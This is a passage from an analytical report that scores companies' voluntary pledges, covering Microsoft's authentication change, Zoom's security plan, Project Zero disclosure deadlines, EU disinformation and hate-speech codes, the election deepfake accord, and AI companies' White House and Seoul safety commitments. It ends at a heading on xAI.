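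Microsoft's *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2020) explained that the first delay was made because the pandemic had changed customers' priorities. By the last delay, customers had been getting monthly warnings for almost a year, but Redmondmag's *Microsoft Permits 3-Month Reprieve Before Ending Basic Authentication for Exchange Online Users* (2022) reported that Microsoft was still struggling to get all of them to switch.

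Microsoft went ahead in January 2023, about 27 months late, so the pledge counts as kept late. In mid-2021, Microsoft had already missed one date and had not set another, and a pessimist could easily have expected the plan to end the way Google's cookie plan did. Both companies were waiting for other organisations to update their software. But Google had promised to wait until the replacements met everyone's needs, while Microsoft switched off unused connections and then set a date for everyone else, whether or not they were ready. Microsoft probably also had less to lose, since its customers paid for their email however they logged in.

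The one remaining exception is SMTP AUTH, a connection that many applications and office devices use to send email. Microsoft added it to the plan in February 2021, as the company noted when it set the October 2022 date (Microsoft, 2021), but then let customers keep basic authentication for it. Microsoft later promised to end this exception in September 2025, but postponed the change again, according to Neowin's *Microsoft has an update on Exchange Online Basic Auth removal*. Because SMTP AUTH was added later, it is fairer to score it as a separate pledge, which has missed its date and has no final outcome. If it is counted as part of the original pledge, that whole pledge has to be scored as narrowed.

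### Zoom's 90-day plan

Zoom's security problems made the news in the spring of 2020, as its video calls became part of daily life for millions of people. On 1 April its chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced seven commitments for the next 90 days, through the end of June.

| Commitment | What Zoom did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop work on features unrelated to privacy, safety or security | Announced a freeze and released more than 100 features during it | Kept on time, by Zoom's account |
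| Review security with outside experts | Said it had done so | Can't be checked |
| Prepare a report on requests for user data | Had only a framework by the end of June, and published the report in December | Kept late |
| Improve its rewards for people who report flaws | Said it had done so | Too vague to score |
| Set up a council of security chiefs from other companies | Created it by 8 April | Kept on time |
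| Hire testers to try to break into its systems | Said it had done so | Can't be checked |
| Hold a weekly public webinar on security | Held the first on 8 April | Kept on time |

Zoom released 100 features during its feature freeze, which exempted privacy, safety and security work. CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards* gives examples that fit the exemption, including stronger encryption, a button for reporting other users, and passwords and waiting rooms as default settings. However, Zoom itself decided which features qualified. The council and the webinar are easier to verify, because Zoom (2020) publicly announced both within about a week of the original promise.

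Zoom confirmed that it had missed the milestone for its report on data requests, according to TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone*. At the end of the 90 days, the company said it had made significant progress on the report's framework, UC Today reported. A generous scorer could still call the commitment kept on time, because Yuan had promised only that Zoom would be "preparing" the report, but it's hard to see why a scorer should be more generous than the company.

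Zoom could start most of its seven tasks within days by hiring people or arranging meetings, whereas Meta had to rebuild services already in use to encrypt private messages. But outsiders can't see most of the results of Zoom's tasks. The same problem arises in scoring AI companies' promises to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* relied on what the companies said about their own security.

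### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

Project Zero sets the 90-day deadline for fixes, and the companies whose products it examines have not promised to meet it. Their record therefore can't be added to a base rate for pledges, but it shows how some of the companies that make pledges behave under an outsider's deadline.

Suppose Project Zero reported a flaw to a company on 1 March under the rules in force from 2021 until November 2026. The company had until 30 May to release a fix. If it released one on 10 April, Project Zero would publish the details 30 days later, on 10 May, to give people time to install it. If the company needed slightly longer and committed to releasing a fix by 13 June, Project Zero could grant a 14-day grace period and publish by 29 June. Without that commitment, Project Zero would publish on 30 May. Flaws that attackers were already using had a deadline of seven days.

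Google Project Zero seldom makes exceptions to its disclosure deadlines. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says it has done so five times in 12 years. One exception was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days.

Google Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ it has since updated, says that companies fixed 96.9% of flaws "under deadline" between February 2015 and July 2025, including fixes made in the grace period. The share is 85% if we count only fixes made by the first date, which is the rule for scoring pledges.

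| Flaws | Number | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed in the grace period | Missed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Reported 2019 to 2021, and since fixed | 346 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Reported June 2025 to early August 2026 | 84 | 73% | 14% | 13% |

The middle row comes from Schoen (2022), who reviewed three years of Project Zero's reports and found that companies took 61 days on average to release a fix. The average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Linux developers averaged 25 days and Microsoft 83, while Oracle missed both the deadline and the grace period on four of its seven flaws. The review's percentages exclude eight flaws that were overdue and still unfixed, and 14 that companies had declined to fix. Counting all 22 as failures would lower the share fixed by day 90 to 80%.

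More recent figures are available because Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 in which it names the company and product within a week of reporting a flaw. It keeps the technical details private until later, so the notice is "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" (Willis, 2025). Because Project Zero lists every flaw in advance, the notices form a cohort. The bottom row of the table combines Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* with its 2026 log, *reporting transparency*, and includes only flaws whose 90 days had run out. For the flaws that companies had fixed, the average time to a fix was 65 days.

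The recent drop is almost entirely due to Google. Nine of the eleven missed deadlines were for flaws in Android or Google's Pixel phones, and Google fixed only 5 of its 17 flaws by day 90. Other companies fixed 56 of 67 by then and another nine in the grace period, which is almost exactly the long-run rate. One of their two misses was a Samsung flaw that was only two days overdue when Project Zero last updated the log. Google had been among the most punctual companies in Schoen's review, with 53 of 56 flaws fixed by day 90, so it's unlikely that Project Zero has always been lenient toward its employer. The logs contain no explanation for the change. Seventeen flaws is a small sample, and a few difficult phone components could account for much of the change.

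### Why companies met the outside deadline more often

Companies probably meet Project Zero's deadline because, if they miss it, attackers and customers can read about a flaw they have not fixed. Google's researchers had reported flaws without a deadline for more than a decade, and Google Project Zero says that many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. After the deadline began, one company responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

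This comparison helps to test whether companies fix flaws quickly because the job is small and well defined, or because it doesn't threaten their revenue in the way that removing cookies might have threatened Google's. Both were also true before the deadline existed, when fixes were slow. But the comparison relies on the memory of the team that designed the deadline, and the whole industry may have become faster for other reasons. Schoen's figures suggest that it did, because the average fix got 15 days faster between 2019 and 2021 while the deadline stayed at 90 days.

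Whether a company can meet a deadline still depends on the size of the job. Schoen found that for 75 flaws in three browsers whose code is public, developers took an average of nine days to publish a fix and another 37 to get it to users. Most of the 90 days is therefore slack for a company that can release software when it wants to. Schoen suspected that Microsoft was slow and often needed the grace period because it normally releases security updates once a month. When the job was much bigger, as with Spectre and Meltdown, Project Zero extended the deadline. A 90-day limit would probably not have worked for basic authentication either, because Microsoft couldn't update its customers' software for them.

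The effect of revenue is harder to judge. Microsoft's login change and Zoom's report on data requests were both late, although neither seemed to threaten much income, so companies can miss deadlines even without a financial conflict. None of these cases combines a strict outside deadline with a serious threat to revenue, so we can't tell whether the penalty would still work if meeting the deadline were expensive.

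Project Zero's success rate also makes the companies look somewhat better than they are. The team chose a deadline it thought the companies could meet, and Schoen warned that they may fix the flaws it reports faster than those reported by others, because of the threat of publication. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from taking time away from other security work.

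The penalty seems to have sped up work that companies could already do. That is a more limited success than one might infer from the 85%, but the companies that signed CISA's pledge faced no comparable pressure even to report what they had done.

Project Zero is now making the deadline much stricter. On 13 November 2026 it abolished the grace period and the 30-day wait after a fix, so it will publish every flaw on day 90 unless an exception applies. It has pledged to cut the limit to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI has made it much faster to find flaws and to work out from a fix how to attack people who have not installed it. AI has also increased the number of flaws Project Zero finds. In early November, 44 of its reports had not yet reached their deadline, and 33 of those were waiting for Apple.

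The new limits will test how much the deadline affects how quickly companies fix flaws. Companies fixed 37% of the 84 recent flaws within 60 days and 21% within 30, so most fixes will have to come considerably faster. Silvanovich writes that some companies told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately could slow fixes, because a company that knows it can't meet a deadline may stop trying.

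## Content pledges: disinformation, hate speech and election deepfakes

Outsiders can check whether a software company has fixed a flaw more easily than they can check how a social network handles false or hateful posts, because usually only the network knows which posts it reviewed and why it left them up. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has tried to deal with this through codes of conduct. Platforms agree to a list of promises, then either report on their own work or let outside groups test whether they are keeping them.

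Most promises in these codes have no end date. A company that agrees to label false posts is supposed to keep doing it, so it can keep the promise one year and break it the next. The dates come from the monitoring. One code requires company reports every six months, and the other sets a 24-hour limit for reviewing complaints. Anyone counting dated pledges should therefore label these cases separately.

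### Signing up to the disinformation code

Platforms first agreed to an EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Reviewers found it vague and hard to measure, and a stronger version with 44 commitments and 128 measures replaced it in 2022. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, explain that each commitment sets an aim, its measures are the steps towards that aim, and most measures list facts or figures that the company has to report. Under Commitment 27, for example, platforms would give researchers access to data through an independent body that vetted the researchers. The four measures were to help set up the body, help pay for it, share data through it, and run pilot projects until it existed. A company that accepted the measure on paying for the body had to disclose its funding of the body.

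A company can accept only part of the code. It files a subscription document for each of its services, listing the measures it accepts, and signatories agreed to choose those "pertinent and relevant" to the service. In 2022 Facebook signed up to 112 measures and WhatsApp to 33. The largest platforms then report every six months on a common template. The code is easier to score than most company promises because the documents show what each service promised and when it withdrew a promise.

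### Incomplete reports and Twitter's exit

The platforms published their first reports in early 2023, 859 pages in all. Mündges and Park had two people independently read each section and mark whether the company had supplied the information each measure required. With Twitter excluded, the written answers were incomplete for 49% of measures and the figures were incomplete for 58%. The other four companies differed little, though TikTok had the fewest gaps, Microsoft the most incomplete answers and Meta the most missing figures.

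The marking was strict, since an answer counted as incomplete if it left out one of several relevant points. But some of the gaps were large. In the section on helping users think critically about media, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its fact-checking labels but offered little evidence. As with CISA's pledge, a gap in a report doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

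Twitter's report fell short on every measure the researchers assessed. It had many empty sections, and other passages seemed to come straight from the company's website. In May 2023 Twitter, now called X, left the code under its new owner, Elon Musk.

The code was voluntary, so Twitter could lawfully leave, though its exit counts as dropped. The report it filed months earlier broke a reporting promise that still applied at the time. Breaking a promise and withdrawing from it can lead to the same score, but they differ in how much blame the company deserves, and sometimes in whether a regulator can punish it. Someone forecasting whether a promise will still stand in three years has to count both.

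### What the 2025 ratings measured

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) is a later evaluation for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers. It covers January to June 2024 and eight commitments on media literacy, research and fact-checking. Reviewers rated each company's compliance as high, partial or low, and compared its claims with outside sources where they could.

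| Company | High | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only four of the 32 ratings were high. Botan and Meyer add that Microsoft's poor result should be considered together with the particular risks of its search engine, Bing, and its professional network, LinkedIn.

These ratings depend heavily on how well a company documents its work. EDMO also asked 91 experts from 25 countries how useful the work was, and their answers didn't match the ratings. TikTok got a high rating for giving researchers access to data, but the experts judged its support for researchers poor. Desmarais reports in *Big Tech isn’t doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* that researchers had trouble getting data from TikTok because of an "opaque application process". Meta's reports on research, by contrast, earned two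 partial ratings and a low one, but the experts called its support excellent.

Both of Google's high ratings were for fact-checking, and fact-checkers dispute them. Their association, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), argued in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that YouTube, which Google owns, never took any real steps towards its fact-checking commitments. YouTube had once reported agreements with "EU-based" fact-checkers that turned out to cover countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. EFCSN has a stake in this, because it wants platforms to pay its members. Part of the disagreement may also be because EDMO rated YouTube together with Google Search, which did show fact-checks next to its results, about 120 million times every six months in the EU.

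### The cuts of January 2025

From the start, the platforms and the Commission meant the 2022 code to become an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. That status took effect on 1 July 2025. Independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed up to, and after a negative finding a platform has a month to respond to the auditors' recommendations. Regulators can also use the code as a benchmark for whether a platform is doing enough about disinformation. A company can still turn down a measure, but is then expected to show that its alternative works at least as well.

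On 22 January 2025, about five months before the change, the Commission published new subscription documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The nonprofit Democracy Reporting International (DRI), itself a signatory, compared them with the 2022 versions in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, which is the source of the counts.

| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
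|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

The total fell by 31%, from 845 to 581. Democracy Reporting International's slide deck *Analysis of CoP Commitments* has slightly different counts for three services but the same overall fall.

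The 31% understates the change because it includes measures about running the code, such as maintaining its website and attending its task force, and companies kept most of those. In the six sections that deal with disinformation itself, the slides show that the number of measures fell 44%, from 490 to 273. Support for fact-checkers fell the most, by 64%.

The companies gave several reasons:

- Google said the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for Search and YouTube, and that both had other ways for users to check facts. It didn't list them in the document.
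- Microsoft said fact-checking was out of proportion to LinkedIn's risks. It also said that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague to audit.
- Google, Microsoft and TikTok said the measures on political advertising no longer applied, because they don't allow political ads.

The third reason is the most persuasive, because a service without political ads has none to label, but it explains only about a fifth of the cuts. DRI replied that a ban also needs enforcing, and that political actors had evaded TikTok's ban during Romania's elections. TikTok did say it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures.

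LinkedIn's first argument is hard to reconcile with its 2024 risk assessment, which rated election misinformation a "high" risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among the remedies. Its argument about vague terms is better, since a company might reasonably worry about an auditor failing it on an undefined phrase. But LinkedIn had accepted the same wording in 2022, when no auditor was going to check, so the prospect of enforcement seems to have affected what it was willing to promise.

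DRI also says the conversion led the platforms to reconsider their subscriptions. Meta dropped only three measures each for WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fell outside the DSA. This only weakly supports that explanation, because Meta's cuts for Facebook and Instagram were also fairly small.

### Whether the cuts broke a promise

The companies could lawfully withdraw from measures in a voluntary code, but EFCSN disputes whether they can still benefit from the code after doing so. It points out that platforms had agreed to accept every measure relevant to their services if they wanted to use the code as evidence of complying with the DSA. Their earlier reports had presented fact-checking as central to their work, and the code's preamble doesn't mention LinkedIn's proportionality test. EFCSN therefore wants the platforms to sign up to the fact-checking measures again or give up the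 legal protection. This is a reasonable argument about what companies should get for promising less, but it doesn't make the withdrawal a breach.

Google did break a promise shortly afterwards. Its next report covered the second half of 2024, when Search and YouTube were still signed up to most of the fact-checking measures. Google wrote "not subscribed" in the parts of the template meant for describing what they had done. It withdrew in January 2025 but still had a duty to report on the previous six months.

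In June 2025 Google announced that Search would stop showing fact-checks next to its results. EFCSN complained that Google hadn't told the code's task force. The removal broke no promise in the fact-checking part of the code, because by then Search was no longer signed up to any of those measures, though it might well have broken one a year earlier.

All four companies and all eleven of their services score as narrowed. Counting individual measures gives a milder result, since the 2025 total was still 69% of the 2022 total. On the fact-checking section alone, Search, YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn score as dropped because they left every measure in it. The four companies and Twitter are the five platform companies whose first reports Mündges and Park examined. Two years after those reports, none of the five was still committed to everything it had signed up to.

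### Meta's decision on fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before the new documents came out, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme with outside organisations in the United States. Meta planned to replace it with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which volunteers write corrections to posts.

The announcement made news around the world, but it is most fairly recorded as a policy reversal, not a failed pledge. The EU code did not cover what Meta did in the United States, and running a programme for years is not the same as promising to continue it. This classification would change if Meta turned out to have promised to keep the US programme going until a certain date.

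Meta mostly kept the promise it had made in the EU. Facebook and Instagram each retained nine of their eleven fact-checking measures, and EFCSN reported in September 2025 that they still had 29 fact-checking partners covering every EU country except Malta. However, Meta said it would keep reviewing whether those measures still suited its services.

TikTok had also kept some fact-checking measures, but only on condition that similar services did the same. If Meta withdrew, TikTok could withdraw too without breaking its pledge. Counting the two pledges as independent would therefore overstate how secure they are.

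### The first reports under the new rules

Companies published their first reports under the code's new legal status on 24 March 2026, covering July to December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The reports included sections on the war in Ukraine and on elections. The Commission announced the reports without assessing them, as Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* noted, so publication does not show that the companies complied.

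If companies dropped the measures they were least likely to fulfil, their compliance rates could rise even if they did no more than before. A fair comparison would measure future compliance against the 2022 list.

### The 24-hour promise on hate speech

The EU's code on illegal hate speech is older and much shorter. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it on 31 May 2016, and others joined later. In its main promise, which is easy to measure, companies agreed to review the majority of hate speech notices within 24 hours and remove the posts if necessary.

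Michalon (2025) explains in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* how the Commission tested this. For about six weeks, civil society groups across the EU reported posts they believed were illegal. They reported each post first as ordinary users and, if the company ignored them, again through a channel for trusted organisations. They then sent the Commission a record of what happened.

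The figures below come from three European Commission documents: *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2018), *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) and *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51.4% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81.7% | 70% |
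| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The companies as a group missed the target in the first round. In the second, they averaged just over half, but Twitter managed only 39%. All of them met the target in the third round, in late 2017, about a year and a half after the first four signed. Measured from the signing, the pledge counts as kept late.

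The review rate then fell by 26 percentage points between the 2020 and 2022 results, but every company the Commission assessed still met the target. In 2022 TikTok reviewed 91.7% of notices within a day, YouTube 83.3%, Facebook 63.8%, Instagram 56.9% and Twitter 54.3%. Because the pledge was to review only "the majority" of notices within a day, a company could get much worse without breaking it. In the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), vice-president Věra Jourová called the trend "worrying" and told platforms to devote enough resources to the work.

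The removal figures are less useful for judging whether companies kept their pledges. The companies had not promised to remove every post that a monitor reported, and they sometimes disagreed that a post was illegal. Facebook disputed 15.5% of its cases in 2022.

### Whether platforms behave differently during tests

The Commission told companies roughly when a test would take place, but not the exact dates. Many monitors suspected that platforms made a special effort during that period. One told Michalon in 2019 that nobody at the companies' European headquarters took sick leave or holidays while a test was running. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew about the tests but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

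Several monitoring groups ran their own tests outside the official rounds. Michalon compared data that one project, sCAN, had collected during and outside those rounds. With few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official rounds. A bigger project, SafeNet, monitored platforms continuously from January 2023 and gathered between about 1,700 and 7,200 cases for each. On average, most companies fell well short of the code's promises.

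The unofficial tests have weaknesses too. They didn't always cover the same countries, and results can vary widely between countries. In one project, platforms assessed 98% of the posts that monitors reported in Estonia and 2% in Romania. The monitors also campaign for stricter enforcement. But the projects repeatedly found worse results outside the official rounds, and the sCAN comparison used the same organisations' data from inside and outside those rounds. The official figures probably show what companies can do when they expect a test, and overstate what they do the rest of the year.

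No official round took place between 2022 and late 2025, while the Commission and the companies worked on a new version of the code. The new version became part of the DSA system in January 2025 and kept the target of reviewing at least half of notices within 24 hours. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) concludes that the platforms involved in a test in November and December 2025 met the target, but that the results cannot be compared with earlier rounds because the method had changed.

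The monitors' own figures for YouTube are different. INACH (2026), the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the test, reported that YouTube assessed 20% of notices within 24 hours, compared with 82% for Instagram, 77% for TikTok, 72% for Facebook and 55% for X. The monitors saw no sign of any assessment for 74% of the notices sent to YouTube.

Differences in counting could explain some of this discrepancy. If a platform reviews a notice, leaves the post up and tells nobody, INACH's method records no assessment, and YouTube has long been poor at replying to people who report posts. The Commission said that every platform in the test except X disputed a significant share of cases or classed them as errors, often because monitors had used the wrong reporting channel. INACH's figures also left out two of the participating organisations. YouTube kept the promise in 2025 by the Commission's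 count but missed it by a wide margin by INACH's, so its result is best recorded as disputed until someone reconciles the two. The other four platforms passed on both.

INACH found that platforms did considerably better than in the previous year, when there was no official test. That could mean the code's new legal status made them more careful, or just that they knew the Commission was monitoring them again. A separate finding points towards the second explanation. The Slovak group digiQ reported in INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content that ordinary users had reported through its legal complaints form. TikTok's median was half an hour, though nearly 80% of the content stayed up. Facebook's median was far longer than 24 hours, but one country's results can't settle the question.

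### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

Technology companies announced an accord on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The companies were especially worried about ones that faked a candidate's words or misled people about how to vote. More than 40 countries were due to hold elections that year, according to the conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the companies had agreed to take "reasonable precautions". The accord eventually had 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

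The accord had eight commitments. Companies would develop tools such as watermarks, assess the risks of their AI models, detect deceptive election content and respond to it. They would also work with one another, be open with the public about their policies, consult outside experts and help educate voters. The accord applied to the 2024 elections, which gave it a rough end date, but Just Security pointed out afterward that it had few concrete benchmarks.

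In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried to assess what the signatories had done. It looked at three chances companies had to report progress: a letter from US senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and the centre's own request in December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half contributed to the website update, and 12 of the 27 answered the centre. Across the three, companies addressed an average of 66% of the eight commitments.

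The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and took the companies' claims as true. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that hadn't filed a report on the occasion being rated, and the rest to companies whose report skipped the commitment. Anthropic, for example, told Warner about seven of its eight commitments but left out educating the public, so it received a "not met" for that one.

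A company could also get different ratings for the same commitment. Google's website update mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, and the centre rated it "partly met" for public education. Google's letter to Warner described election information panels and €25 million for media literacy programmes, and the centre rated it "met". The centre used each company's best rating in its final table, which reduces this problem for companies that reported several times but not for those that reported once or never.

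The companies' replies gave the centre little evidence. It had asked some of them about both the accord and their 2023 commitments to the White House in the same message. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described security certifications, tests for chemical and biological risks, and watermarks on AI-generated images and video. The watermarks are relevant to the accord, but Schrantz does not mention elections. Arm, which designs computer chips, sent a paragraph about its work on standards for tracing where digital content comes from. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, pointed to an update it had already published. Google also pointed to a published update on the accord, but it answered in detail about the White House commitments and mentioned there that its Gemini chatbot would answer only certain kinds of questions about elections.

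Most of the accord is too vague to score. The companies did not withdraw from it, so it should not be scored as "dropped", and a short reply to a researcher isn't evidence that they broke it. The promise to be open with the public comes closest to being testable, but a company that stayed off the accord's website could have published its policies elsewhere, and the accord did not require companies to answer the Brennan Center. The Brennan Center also found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024, but we can't tell from this whether the companies' precautions contributed.

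## What AI companies promised governments

When the Brennan Center asked Google about its promises, the company gave its most detailed answers about an earlier set of eight, which it and other AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. Almost none of those had a deadline. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The Seoul promise is much easier to score because every company promised the same thing by the same date, and anyone could check whether each had published a framework.

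### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House said the companies would start immediately, and the companies said they would continue until regulations on the same issues came into force. Neither statement set a deadline for finishing anything.

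The commitments also covered fewer products than their wording suggests. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's best existing model. A company that built no such model had little opportunity to break the commitments.

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no question. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024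 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

| What the companies promised | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, using their own staff and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with one another and with governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 | 17% or 23% |
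| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The companies averaged 53% overall (the paper's abstract gives 52%). OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score for model weights. Palantir has all three points in the full table of scores, which makes the companies' average 23%, but the introduction lists it among eleven companies with none, which makes the average 17%.

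These scores reflect the public evidence that Wang and colleagues found, not the share of promises that companies kept. A zero means only that they found no such evidence. The companies had promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how, and they have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. The 17% therefore shows how little outsiders can check, and the actual protection could be much better or no better at all.

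The promise to report publicly is the exception, because missing evidence there is much closer to a broken promise. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues point out that doing so is in the companies' commercial interest anyway. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for publishing safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven could reply that none of their models was powerful enough for the commitment to apply.

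High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them had nothing to mark because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

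Companies could also earn a point for a fairly weak effort. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments a year after the first signings, but that many were doing so weakly. His example was the promise to reward people who report flaws. OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, and the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Five months later, the Wang study gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on that commitment. The companies may have improved their schemes in between, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a lower standard than Stein-Perlman did.

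The vague wording made such differences likely. Phrases such as "protect children" and "advance privacy" are hard to mark as done or not done, even with good evidence. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of answers.

The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The second group had only two months less to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Promises about protecting model weights make little sense for a company that mostly uses other companies' models. The scores can't show how much of this work the companies would have done without signing.

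### The Seoul deadline

The UK government published the Seoul agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024, and added more companies to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. According to the full text in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't, it had to commit not to develop or deploy the model. Companies could change the content of their frameworks as the science developed if they publicly explained why, but this exception didn't apply to the date the frameworks were due.

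METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, counts twenty signatories in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including four that joined after the original sixteen. The paper also names twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025.

| Signatory | First full framework | On 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Published |
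| OpenAI | December 2023 | Published |
| Google | May 2024 | Published |
| Naver | 2024 | Published |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | Published |
| xAI | August 2025 | Draft only |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None by December 2025 | Missed |
| Magic (joined later) | 2024 | Published |
| Nvidia (joined later) | By December 2025 | Uncertain |
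| Two others (joined later) | None by December 2025 | Missed |

Nine of the original sixteen companies had published a full framework by the deadline, xAI had published a draft, and six had published nothing. Including Magic and Nvidia, which signed later, brings the number with some kind of framework to twelve. The original sixteen are the fairer group to judge, because a company that joined in the last few days could have waited to sign until its framework was ready.

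The deadline seems to have affected when companies published their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so their success is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks in the ten days or so before the deadline, and xAI published its draft on the day itself. It's hard to explain that timing without the summit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Some of the five might have published eventually anyway, but the deadline at least made them do it sooner, and no one can show that the White House commitments had even that much effect.

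The agreement covered only "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several of the six companies that published nothing could argue that they were not making any. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. But all six knew what they made when they signed, and Cohere, G42 and Naver published frameworks although they were not leading the field either.

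The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, has more recent entries for two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and lists both as signatories without a published framework. In November 2025 the institute had recorded Z.ai's framework as published, but METR did not include Z.ai in its list the following month, and the institute now says there is none. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give one to the EU's AI Office. An unpublished framework would not satisfy the Seoul pledge, which was to publish one.

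Twelve of twenty is therefore the best available count for late 2026, though it is a little out of date for the companies the institute does not cover. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published anything sixteen months after the deadline.

### xAI's missed date

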